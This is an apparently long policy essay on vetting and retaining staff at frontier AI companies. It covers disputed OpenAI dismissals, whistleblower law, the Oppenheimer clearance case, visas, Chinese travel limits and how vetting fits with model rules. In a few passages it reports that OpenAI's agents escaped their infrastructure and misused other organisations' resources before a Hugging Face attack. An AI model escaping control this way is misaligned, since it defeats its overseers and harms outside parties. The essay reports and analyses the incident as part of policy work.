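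The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October, and in posts on social media. Korbak said the company told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not identify any message or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He had been working on agreements between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

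OpenAI said it dismissed Wang because she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had not done so. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes. If her account is right, OpenAI dismissed her partly because of its own failure to remove an old permission.

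The two sides disagree most sharply about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, call the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and say policies were "being developed in real time". Both could be partly right. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Bloomberg reported that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company may have a clear general rule against disclosing such details but not have decided how much an outside investigator needs to be told to understand how agents escaped from that infrastructure.

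It is unclear from the public evidence whether OpenAI punished dissent. In the company's favour, an unnamed research leader told staff that OpenAI strongly agreed with what the three had recommended, including continued access for outside evaluators. OpenAI may also have good reasons not to publish the details of a leak. But Korbak says he never received details he could answer, and Wang says the company's reasons do not add up. The three had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but they say nobody at OpenAI ever put that allegation to them. METR declined to comment to NPR.

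The three also warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their letter is the main evidence for this, and they are not neutral witnesses. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because employees who cannot tell which contact with METR was forbidden can protect themselves by avoiding METR altogether.

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. In 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, citing a leak. He said he had earlier written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak, an account that thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of his warnings. His case shows that critics and security officers can want the same thing, since by 2026 the company was moving engineers to fix its security.

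### What whistleblower law protects

California has the most specific protection for AI staff. Its general whistleblower law covers employees who report suspected legal violations. SB 53, a state law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, added protection for certain employees who report grave dangers, even if no law has been broken. Congress was still considering a broader rule in August 2026.

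| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | All employees | A suspected violation of law | Government, or someone in the company with authority to act |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | The attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people in the company |
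| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees of AI companies | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | Government, or people in the company |

SB 53 (text on FindLaw) helps employees most once a dispute reaches court. Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can usually point to another reason for a dismissal. Under SB 53, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

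The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 have wide gaps. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees will struggle to estimate this in advance, and that it is unclear which employees the law covers. It does not cover contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, although the employee can also sue for damages.

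Federal law has even more gaps. It already protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and a separate law gives a version of this protection to employees of federal contractors. Some AI companies have federal contracts, but it is unclear how far that law covers work unrelated to those contracts. Other private employees depend mainly on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the broader protection to AI companies' employees, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment also covers contractors.

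The protection is narrower still when a disclosure contains trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has shielded people from trade-secret claims if they confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could therefore show the attorney general a confidential document that proved a breach of SB 53. The federal shield might not apply if the document revealed only a danger that broke no law.

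Agencies may not revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but a report containing classified information must go to an authorised recipient, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Giving the same information to METR or a journalist could be a crime. If the NSA brings AI companies' cryptography research under clearance rules, as it has considered, the staff who do that research may lose much of their freedom to consult outside experts.

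None of these laws clearly protects disclosures to a private evaluator. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, thought they probably should not, though he had not decided whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. A private group may have weak security, and a law that protected every disclosure to an outside group would give a thief an easy excuse. But evaluators may understand a dangerous model better than the officials who are allowed to hear about it. LawAI wants California's agencies to have access to specialist expertise.

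### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

The government used a clearance against one critic, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he led the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which in October 1949 recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and Oppenheimer's opponents accused him of obstructing it.

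The Commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, although it knew that many of his friends and relatives had been communists. In December 1953 it suspended his clearance and sent him a list of charges, most of which repeated this information. The list also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. The Commission's lawyer could read secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not, and the FBI had listened to his conversations with those lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Commission upheld the decision four to one on 29 June, the day before the clearance would have expired anyway. Its majority relied on his character and associations, not on his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

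The case against Oppenheimer had some basis, since he admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But officials had known about this for years and had continued to trust him with secrets. The main change since 1947 was his position in a policy dispute. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, energy secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules in reaching it.

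An AI company could treat Zhou in the same way. Her file will always show that she has a brother at a Chinese state-owned company and that she left a start-up off her questionnaire. If she later opposes the release of a model, a manager could bring up both again. A company can guard against this by requiring new information before anyone reopens a concern that an adjudicator has resolved.

### Safeguards for people under suspicion

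Written grounds would have made the largest difference at OpenAI. If the company had named the messages to METR that broke its rules, Korbak could have responded by citing the instructions he had at the time. Wang's requests to the IT department would have confirmed or refuted her account within a day. Oppenheimer received written charges and still lost his security clearance, but the charges left a record of what officials held against him.

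Written reasons for dismissal could tell a spy what investigators know. To reduce this risk, the company can suspend access at once and decide on dismissal after it has secured the evidence. It can then describe the conduct and the rule it broke without revealing how it found out.

Investigators should not answer to anyone the employee has criticised. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had opposed Oppenheimer over the hydrogen bomb, yet he helped prepare the case against him and then voted on it. Someone with no part in the dispute might have refused to reopen facts that the Commission had accepted in 1947. At OpenAI, an independent investigator could have asked METR what Korbak had told it and asked Balesni's managers what they had approved.

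An appeal does little good if the people who brought the case also decide it, as happened with Oppenheimer's. Nuclear plant workers who lose access can ask for an impartial review. An AI company could offer the same through a small panel that includes at least one outsider it trusts to read the secret evidence. With such a panel, the three OpenAI employees could have contested the findings before the findings became public. If the panel had upheld the dismissals, their former colleagues would have had more reason to believe the company.

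A protected channel to a regulator would have let Aschenbrenner take his warning about security to someone other than OpenAI's leaders. It would not have helped Wang, whose dispute was about an inbox, or Oppenheimer, who was already advising the government. It also would not have covered Korbak's and Balesni's conversations with outside evaluators. For those conversations, a company needs a written list of approved organisations and topics, and it can apply the two-person rule to each sensitive disclosure so that it is clear afterwards who allowed it.

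The reporting channel matters most before an accident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger would have covered an engineer who noticed those signs only if the engineer held a job the law covers and had reason to expect harm on the scale it requires. Under Grassley's bill, a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger to the public would have been enough.

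## Keeping experts and attracting new ones

Access limits and exit searches can keep files inside a company, but departing researchers still take what they remember with them. A security chief who wants to protect that knowledge therefore has to care whether researchers want to stay.

Chinese companies hire such people openly, as two ordinary career moves show. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. In December 2025 Tencent named Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist.

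Treating staff well may also prevent some thefts. A setback at work contributed to the decision to steal in 20 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied. Settling disputes quickly and fairly removes some of those grievances, though nobody has measured how much theft this prevents.

### Where researchers train and work

MacroPolo figures for 2024, cited by Just Security, suggest that the United States still attracts most of the researchers China educates, with 72 percent of them working at American institutions. But in an earlier MacroPolo count of the top fifth of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent between 2019 and 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent.

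The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 38 percent of researchers took their first degree in China and 72 percent of those work in the United States, the Chinese-educated researchers working elsewhere make up only about 11 percent of the total. That is far below the 28 percent of researchers who worked in China in 2022. Such a large drop in two years is unlikely, so the counts probably cover different groups, and the 72 percent figure should be read with caution.

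Studies that follow named individuals are more informative. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers had stayed at American institutions since 2019, but they were already established, and younger researchers may choose differently. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, many of them for only a year or so.

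DeepSeek is one company, and it prefers to hire recent graduates of Chinese universities, so its staff may not be typical. But its success shows that retention can achieve only so much. Persuading every Chinese researcher in California to stay would deny China their experience, but it would not have stopped DeepSeek, because the United States never had a chance to keep most of DeepSeek's authors.

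### Visas and permanent residence

An American company that hires a researcher from abroad usually needs a visa for them, most often an H-1B. Federal law makes 65,000 new H-1B visas available each year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American institutions. Universities and non-profit research bodies are exempt from these limits. On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new petitions, for which employers had previously paid roughly $2,000 to $5,000. The order generally did not apply to students already in the country or people renewing a visa, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*. Those exemptions cover many AI researchers, who often come to the United States for a doctorate and stay.

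Two US judges have ruled against the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts sided with 20 states that had challenged the fee, ruling that it was an unlawful tax. An appeals court refused on 24 July to suspend that ruling, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). Trump nevertheless extended the order in September for another year. On 30 September Judge Haywood Gilliam in California blocked both the original policy and the extension because the agencies had skipped the legally required public consultation. IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026) reports that people born in India received 71 percent of approved petitions in fiscal year 2024, and people born in China about 12 percent.

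A permanent fee could harm AI research more. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), which the Department of Homeland Security proposed in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limits. That includes petitions for people with American advanced degrees, so a company hiring a new Stanford graduate would have to pay. Because the department is consulting the public, the rule would avoid the fault Gilliam found. It is less clear whether the rule would satisfy Sorokin, because the fee would help fund the wider immigration system, including work by the Justice, State and Labor departments.

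Frontier AI companies could afford the $100,000 H-1B fee. If Anthropic had paid it for each of its 219 approvals since fiscal year 2021, the total would have been about $22 million, which is small for a company of its size. For a start-up with ten employees, even one fee would be a significant expense. The fee therefore favours the largest companies, and it may also push work abroad. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, found that when the United States cut the number of H-1B visas in 2004, multinational firms hired more skilled staff at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. Pavithran reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, has moved to expand in India as the rules change. Employing researchers abroad lets a company keep them, but it has to vet them in a country where records may be harder to check.

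Permanent residence helps keep experts more than a temporary visa does. An H-1B holder who loses a job normally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave. If the company's vetting office refuses Sun Hao access to his project and his manager then dismisses him, he may have to take his AI skills back to China within two months. A permanent resident could join another American company, and the deemed-export rule wouldn't apply to him. But the law limits the share of employment-based green cards for people born in any one country, so Indian and Chinese applicants often wait years longer than others.

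In October 2025, days after the American fee took effect, China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign science and technology graduates enter without an employer to sponsor them. Few figures exist on how many AI researchers have used it.

### Pay and computing power

High pay attracts researchers, but it is less reliable at keeping them. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some AI specialists packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. That year, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated from career records that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its staff for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. Although Meta's largest offers came after the period SignalFire studied, and its staff do many kinds of work besides AI, the ranking suggests that researchers weigh colleagues, purpose and the quality of the work along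 with pay.

Companies can make leaving expensive by paying employees in shares that they receive gradually. This gives employees a reason to stay until the next batch arrives, but the incentive weakens once they can sell their shares. It also does little to keep them if a rival is willing to replace whatever they give up.

Researchers also want enough computing power to test their ideas. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025, while advertising Meta's data centres, that recruits asked for few people to manage and as many AI chips as possible. But in a 2022 CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, most did not consider computing power their main constraint. That survey came before the boom that followed ChatGPT, however, and it covered many people who were not trying to train the largest models.

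China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which recruited early-career scientists from abroad, provides better evidence that resources matter. A 2023 study in *Science* found that the programme attracted able scientists but that the very best tended to turn it down. Those who went to China later published more papers as lead researchers than similar scientists who stayed overseas, mainly because they had more money and larger teams. In AI, the American advantage in chips probably gives researchers a similar reason to work in the United States. A researcher who needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has few places to work in China, so export controls on chips may help to keep people in the United States as well as slowing Chinese laboratories.

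Governments can offer academics computing power, even though they could never match Meta's pay. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot scheme since 2024 that gives researchers access to shared computers, and Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025. These machines are large by university standards but much smaller than those frontier companies use, so they are more likely to keep a professor who studies AI safety than one who wants to train the next leading model.

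### Non-compete clauses and paid notice

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set time after leaving. British courts will enforce one if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. An employer can also put someone who has resigned on garden leave, keeping them on the payroll through a notice period without having them work. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to restrictions of six months to a year, with pay.

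A clause that keeps departing researchers out of the field for a year helps a company protect its algorithmic secrets. If Chinese AI is less than a year behind American AI, as the published estimates suggest, many of the particular methods a researcher knows will have lost much of their value by the end of that year, though the researcher's judgement will stay valuable for longer. But the researcher loses a year in a fast-moving field, and a candidate who knows about the clause may choose a company without one. In November 2025 the British government published options for reform that included limiting the length of such clauses and banning them altogether.

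California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872. A state law that took effect in 2024 makes them void in California even if the employee signed them elsewhere. A company in San Francisco can still sue over stolen trade secrets, but it generally can't stop a researcher from taking a job at a rival. In 2024, a court blocked the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to ban non-competes nationwide.

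In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on these clauses, apparently by accident. Matt Marx and colleagues used patents to follow inventors and found that movement between employers fell by about 8 percent compared with states that still did not enforce the clauses. In a later study they found that inventors became more likely to leave Michigan for such states, especially those whose work had the most influence. These inventors worked in older industries and only had to cross a state line, but the result is still a warning for Britain, because a DeepMind researcher who dislikes the clause might start a career in California.

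Neither tool does much to stop a foreign state from recruiting experts. A British court can order someone in London not to start work for a competitor, but the employer can do little to enforce the order once that person is in Shanghai. The clause works best against moves between companies in the same country, which worry employers more than they worry governments.

### China's limits on leaving

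China has gone further by restricting some AI specialists' travel abroad. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff. By May 2026 the practice had become more formal. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. China had long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists, important university researchers and the heads of state-owned companies.

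On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays that this was not a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of all restricted specialists. Officials had begun telling the people affected, including founders of well-known start-ups, and planned to add more names. Executives whose spouses and children need permission to leave have a strong reason to return from trips abroad. These details come from unnamed sources, and their repetition by several news outlets is not independent confirmation.

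The published law is narrower than the reported practice. Under border rules that took effect on 15 September, Chinese authorities can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after returning. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the measures were not aimed at ordinary travellers. An engineer's child who wants to go on holiday to Japan has not broken any export rule, so the restrictions on families seem to depend on some other power or on informal pressure.

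Officials had in mind the case of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta had agreed to buy it for about $2 billion, and Beijing blocked the deal in April. The travel limits make it harder for other founders to move, but they may also encourage people to leave sooner. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's conclusion that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. A 23-year-old graduate can still leave without permission, and the limits are a reason to go before becoming important enough to need it. Nobody has yet published figures showing whether this is happening.

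The United States has no comparable way of keeping its researchers at home, and copying China's would damage one of America's main attractions. But it can restrict some of the work that its citizens and permanent residents do abroad. Since October 2022, they have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese plants. A similar rule for frontier AI could stop Anna Zhou from training models in Beijing. It would not bind Sun once he had left the country, because he is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

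### China's offers to researchers abroad

China limits departures, but it also pays people to come. Its best-known current programme is Qiming ("enlightenment"). A 2023 Reuters investigation described it as a successor to the Thousand Talents Plan, which had attracted American prosecutors' attention. Reuters found that Qiming offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (then about $420,000 to $700,000) and help to buy a home, and that it did not publish its recruits' names. According to Just Security, Beijing has also approached leading foreign researchers with no ties to China, and President Xi Jinping has set a goal for China to have a competitive advantage in the contest for talent by 2035.

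Such a bonus would impress a university researcher more than an engineer at a frontier AI company, who may earn as much in a year. Someone already rich from shares, like Zhou, is unlikely to move for $700,000. A laboratory of her own, or the chance to care for her mother, might matter more to her. A retention programme that only matches salaries would address neither, but a company could offer her more independence or pay for long visits from her family.

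The travel limits weaken these offers. A researcher thinking of returning to Shanghai now has to consider that, if they succeed there, they may one day need permission for their child to study abroad. American officials could help keep such researchers by making it easy for them to visit home and return, since those who fear being refused re-entry face a similar choice between career and family.

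### The government's own shortage

The US government competes for the same experts but pays much less. Most federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, less than many AI researchers earn in their first job. The June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and new programmes from the Office of Personnel Management. One of these programmes, the US Tech Force, was announced in December 2025 and aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two years of government work at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year.

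For emergencies, the memorandum gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a group of people from outside government who would help with AI security problems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes them as "top non-governmental experts". The memorandum sets no size or budget for the reserve and does not specify whether members would get clearances in advance. The deadline passed on 3 October, and there has been little public sign of a working reserve. Officials were required only to start the effort, so they could have met the deadline by holding a planning meeting. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and pointed to clearance times as a practical difficulty.

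*Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), concludes that existing hiring routes are too slow for a crisis in which the government may need specialists within days. Even the faster ones routinely take three to six months, and clearances can take longer. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so an expert whose hiring began on the first day would have arrived long after it ended.

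LawAI considered three routes the most promising, but each has a gap.

| Hiring route | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the expert's employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including frontier AI companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | The expert may not do work that regular staff already do |
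| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | No way to share the cost with the employer |

Zhou and Sun face further barriers. Sun has the skills but cannot normally get a clearance, because he is not an American citizen. Zhou can apply for one, but she owns shares in her employer, and conflict-of-interest law would generally keep her off government work that could affect their value. She is unlikely to sell them for a few weeks of service. Her employer may also refuse to lend her, since it would probably need her too in any crisis serious enough for the government to call.

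LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a reserve of experts whom the government vets and clears in advance. They would train together, serve for short periods and receive job protection like that of military reservists. LawAI also suggests smaller steps, such as contracts that keep experts on call, quicker interim clearances and a more lenient approach to past drug use. There is a strong case for clearing people in advance, because this moves the slow part of the process to a time when delay does little harm. But it doesn't help non-citizens, and the government would have to keep renewing the list as expertise goes out of date. A company might also worry that if it gave officials a list of its most valuable staff, an agency could try to recruit them.

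### When stricter vetting is worth the lost recruits

Every extra check may put off someone the company wants. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how many people it deters, how much they are worth to the company and how much theft it prevents. The invented company with 4,000 staff, for example, makes offers to 200 researchers a year and is considering stricter vetting that would cost $10,000 per person, or $2 million a year. Each researcher the checks deter would cost it $2 million, because a replacement would start later and achieve less.

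If *d* is the share of recruits who are put off, the yearly cost in millions of dollars is 200 × *d* × 2 + 2. If the vetting prevents exactly one theft in ten years, it pays for itself only if that theft would have cost the company more than ten times the yearly cost.

| Share of recruits put off | Recruits lost in ten years | Cost over ten years | Smallest theft loss that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
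| 1% | 20 | $60 million | $60 million |
| 5% | 100 | $220 million | $220 million |
| 10% | 200 | $420 million | $420 million |
| 20% | 400 | $820 million | $820 million |

The theft of a model's weights may not meet these thresholds, even if the weights are worth billions of dollars. The AI developer keeps the original and the stolen copy soon becomes outdated, so the loss from one theft could be well below what the weights cost to produce. Even so, one theft cost AMSC, a wind-turbine supplier, more than $1 billion in market value.

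The example's weakest assumption is that vetting prevents a whole theft. Jaros and colleagues' figures implied that a good check at hiring would stop only about 9 percent of eventual thieves. At that rate, the company would have to face about 11 thefts in ten years for vetting to prevent one. If it faced only two, vetting would prevent 0.18 thefts on average, and each theft would have to cost more than $1.2 billion to justify losing 5 percent of recruits. Continuous checks could do better, since they might also catch or deter people who turn to theft after being hired.

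Applying the stricter checks to fewer jobs changes the result most. If only 20 of the 200 recruits a year go into the most sensitive posts, checking them and losing 5 percent of them would cost about $22 million over ten years. Even if the narrower programme prevented only half as many thefts, it would break even if each theft caused a loss of $44 million, a fifth of the figure for checking everyone.

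The loss of $2 million per recruit is an average, and the value of individual recruits varies widely. Exceptional researchers have the most alternatives, so an intrusive questionnaire or a six-month wait may deter them more easily than others. Suppose one of the 2,000 people who receive offers over the decade would have made a discovery worth $1 billion. If that person has the same 5 percent chance of being deterred as the rest, the expected cost rises by $50 million. If the chance is 30 percent, it rises by $300 million, which is more than the whole cost in the original example.

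When vetting drives a recruit from one American company to another, the country keeps the expertise that the first company loses. If every American company adopts the same checks, recruits can no longer avoid them by changing employer, and those who still object may go to London, Toronto or Beijing. Common standards would stop companies from competing for recruits by vetting less, but they would raise the share of lost recruits who leave the country.

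No AI company has published the share of candidates it loses to vetting. A company could estimate it by introducing stricter checks in some teams a year before others, then comparing how many candidates accept their offers, how long they wait to start, and where those who decline go instead.

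## Combining checks on people with rules for AI models

Stricter vetting loses a company recruits, so its security chief should identify the dangers that regulating AI models could address instead. Model regulation covers how a company tests a model, documents its dangers and decides whether to release it. Governments have mostly developed these rules separately from personnel security, although the two depend on each other.

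### Why model rules need trustworthy staff

Suppose one of the invented company's 100 weapons and cyber testers asks an unreleased model 1,000 dangerous questions. The model gives useful help with 100 of them, but the tester changes those records to show refusals. The company follows the testing rules but relies on the false records, so it concludes that the model is safe and releases it. The tester may want a bonus that depends on the launch date, or may work for a state that hopes to use the model.

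Penalties for lying may not apply to a company whose own tester deceived it. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the deceived company could rely on that exemption.

A regulator can order a developer to withdraw a model or repair its safeguards, but the order has no effect on a stolen copy in another country.

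Knowledge is even harder to control with rules for AI models, because researchers take it with them when they change jobs. A rule on releasing a particular model does not limit what its engineers build next.

Personnel security also depends on model testing, because a security chief can't decide how sensitive the jobs involving a new model are without knowing what the model can do. If tests show that it can break into well-defended networks, everyone with access to a version without safeguards may need deeper vetting.

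These are good reasons to plan the two together, but they don't show that one agency should run both.

### Which rules already cover vetting

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary (CSET, 2025), but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

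That chapter requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights of unreleased models or to the systems that control this access. Companies must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, limit how many people can reach the weights without a restricted interface, and review permissions at least every six months. They must carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check whether their precautions against insiders work, but the chapter's security appendix does not describe this testing.

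The security appendix also leaves open what the background check must cover. It doesn't mention finances, foreign ties or interviews, and it sets no date for repeating the check. An ordinary commercial search of criminal records and past jobs would probably be enough. A company may even replace the check with another measure if that measure achieves the same objective and the company justifies the change to the EU's AI Office.

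At the invented company, the duty would cover the 30 people who can move the weights and those who manage their access, but not a tester who only sends questions to the model. Under the code, testers should have expertise, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience, but they need not provide evidence of their honesty.

It offers other ways to catch a false test. Companies must normally bring in independent evaluators, and they must send the AI Office at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test. A well-forged record looks like a real one, so someone has to ask the model the same questions again. If one record in ten is false, a random sample of five has about a 41 percent chance of including a false one (1 − 0.9⁵), and a sample of 50 has a more than 99 percent chance.

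SB 53 suggests vetting but doesn't require it. Large developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Neither law sets a minimum standard, but both hold a company to the plan it publishes, which gives companies a reason to promise little. OpenAI's framework mentions screening, so the company could break the law by dropping it, whereas a rival that never promised screening could legally go without it.

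SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign state stole a company's weights, the company might therefore have no duty under this provision to tell California.

The executive order on AI security of 2 June 2026 deals with models, and published accounts of it mention no checks on developers' staff. National security agencies are to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026)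 reports that a draft had proposed 90 days. The order involves vetting only indirectly, because a developer's employees would need clearances to see the classified benchmark. Many may therefore never learn in detail how the government judged their model.

Outsiders also can't check whether the government asks about staff in practice. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting in August produced a voluntary framework, which officials kept private. A September coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the president to publish it. The government offered help with vetting in a separate document, NSPM-11, a few days after the order. The NSA has a role in both, so officials could offer that help first to developers whose models cross the threshold.

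The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary, though its supporters claim it has moral force, as the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) shows. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). In December the companies agreed dates for carrying it out, listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January, by when each company also aims to have convened an independent board committee. None of these commitments mentions vetting, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

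The officials behind the accord could easily add vetting to it. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that agreed on the dates, is director of national intelligence. His office sets the guidelines for security clearances. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair, heads the Office of Personnel Management, which shares responsibility for federal vetting. The January standards could specify who may switch off a safeguard and what check that person must pass.

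| Rules | Legal force | Checks on developers' staff |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Requires background checks, or an alternative that achieves the same objective |
| SB 53 | Binding | Suggests them, by making companies explain how they protect weights from insiders |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Ignores them, going by published accounts |
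| White House accord | Voluntary | Ignores them in its dated commitments |

### Outside evaluators as insiders

Auditors and evaluators need to be vetted too. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026). Evaluators with that access could steal anything an employee could. The EU code addresses this risk by letting companies run background checks on evaluators before giving them access to weights.

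Checking these evaluators for foreign ties would miss their conflicts of interest with AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations article, by a former chief AI officer of the NSA, points out that in many cases the companies have paid the evaluators for testing and evaluation, and have hired away their staff with higher pay. An evaluator hoping for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient. The article proposes that the companies fund evaluators through an independent non-profit.

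A company could also use a security check to keep out an evaluator who might embarrass it. To prevent this, a regulator could maintain a list of evaluators who have already passed a check, so that the company cannot reject them on security grounds without new evidence.

AI companies can share test results with governments and still maintain security. Toner argued that the information governments most need, such as test results and the reasons for thinking a model is safe, overlaps very little with trade secrets. For more sensitive material, an auditor can work inside the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement.

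### Vetting as evidence in risk reports

In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues proposed that companies include vetting in the evidence that a model is safe to use internally. Companies use their newest models themselves before the public can. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports on the risks of such use, and the EU code arguably does too, but all three leave companies much freedom over what the reports include.

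The proposal applies the detective's questions of means, motive and opportunity both to AI models that might misbehave and to employees who might misuse them. For employees, a company would report:

- **Means:** how much more an internal model would help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack than public models do.
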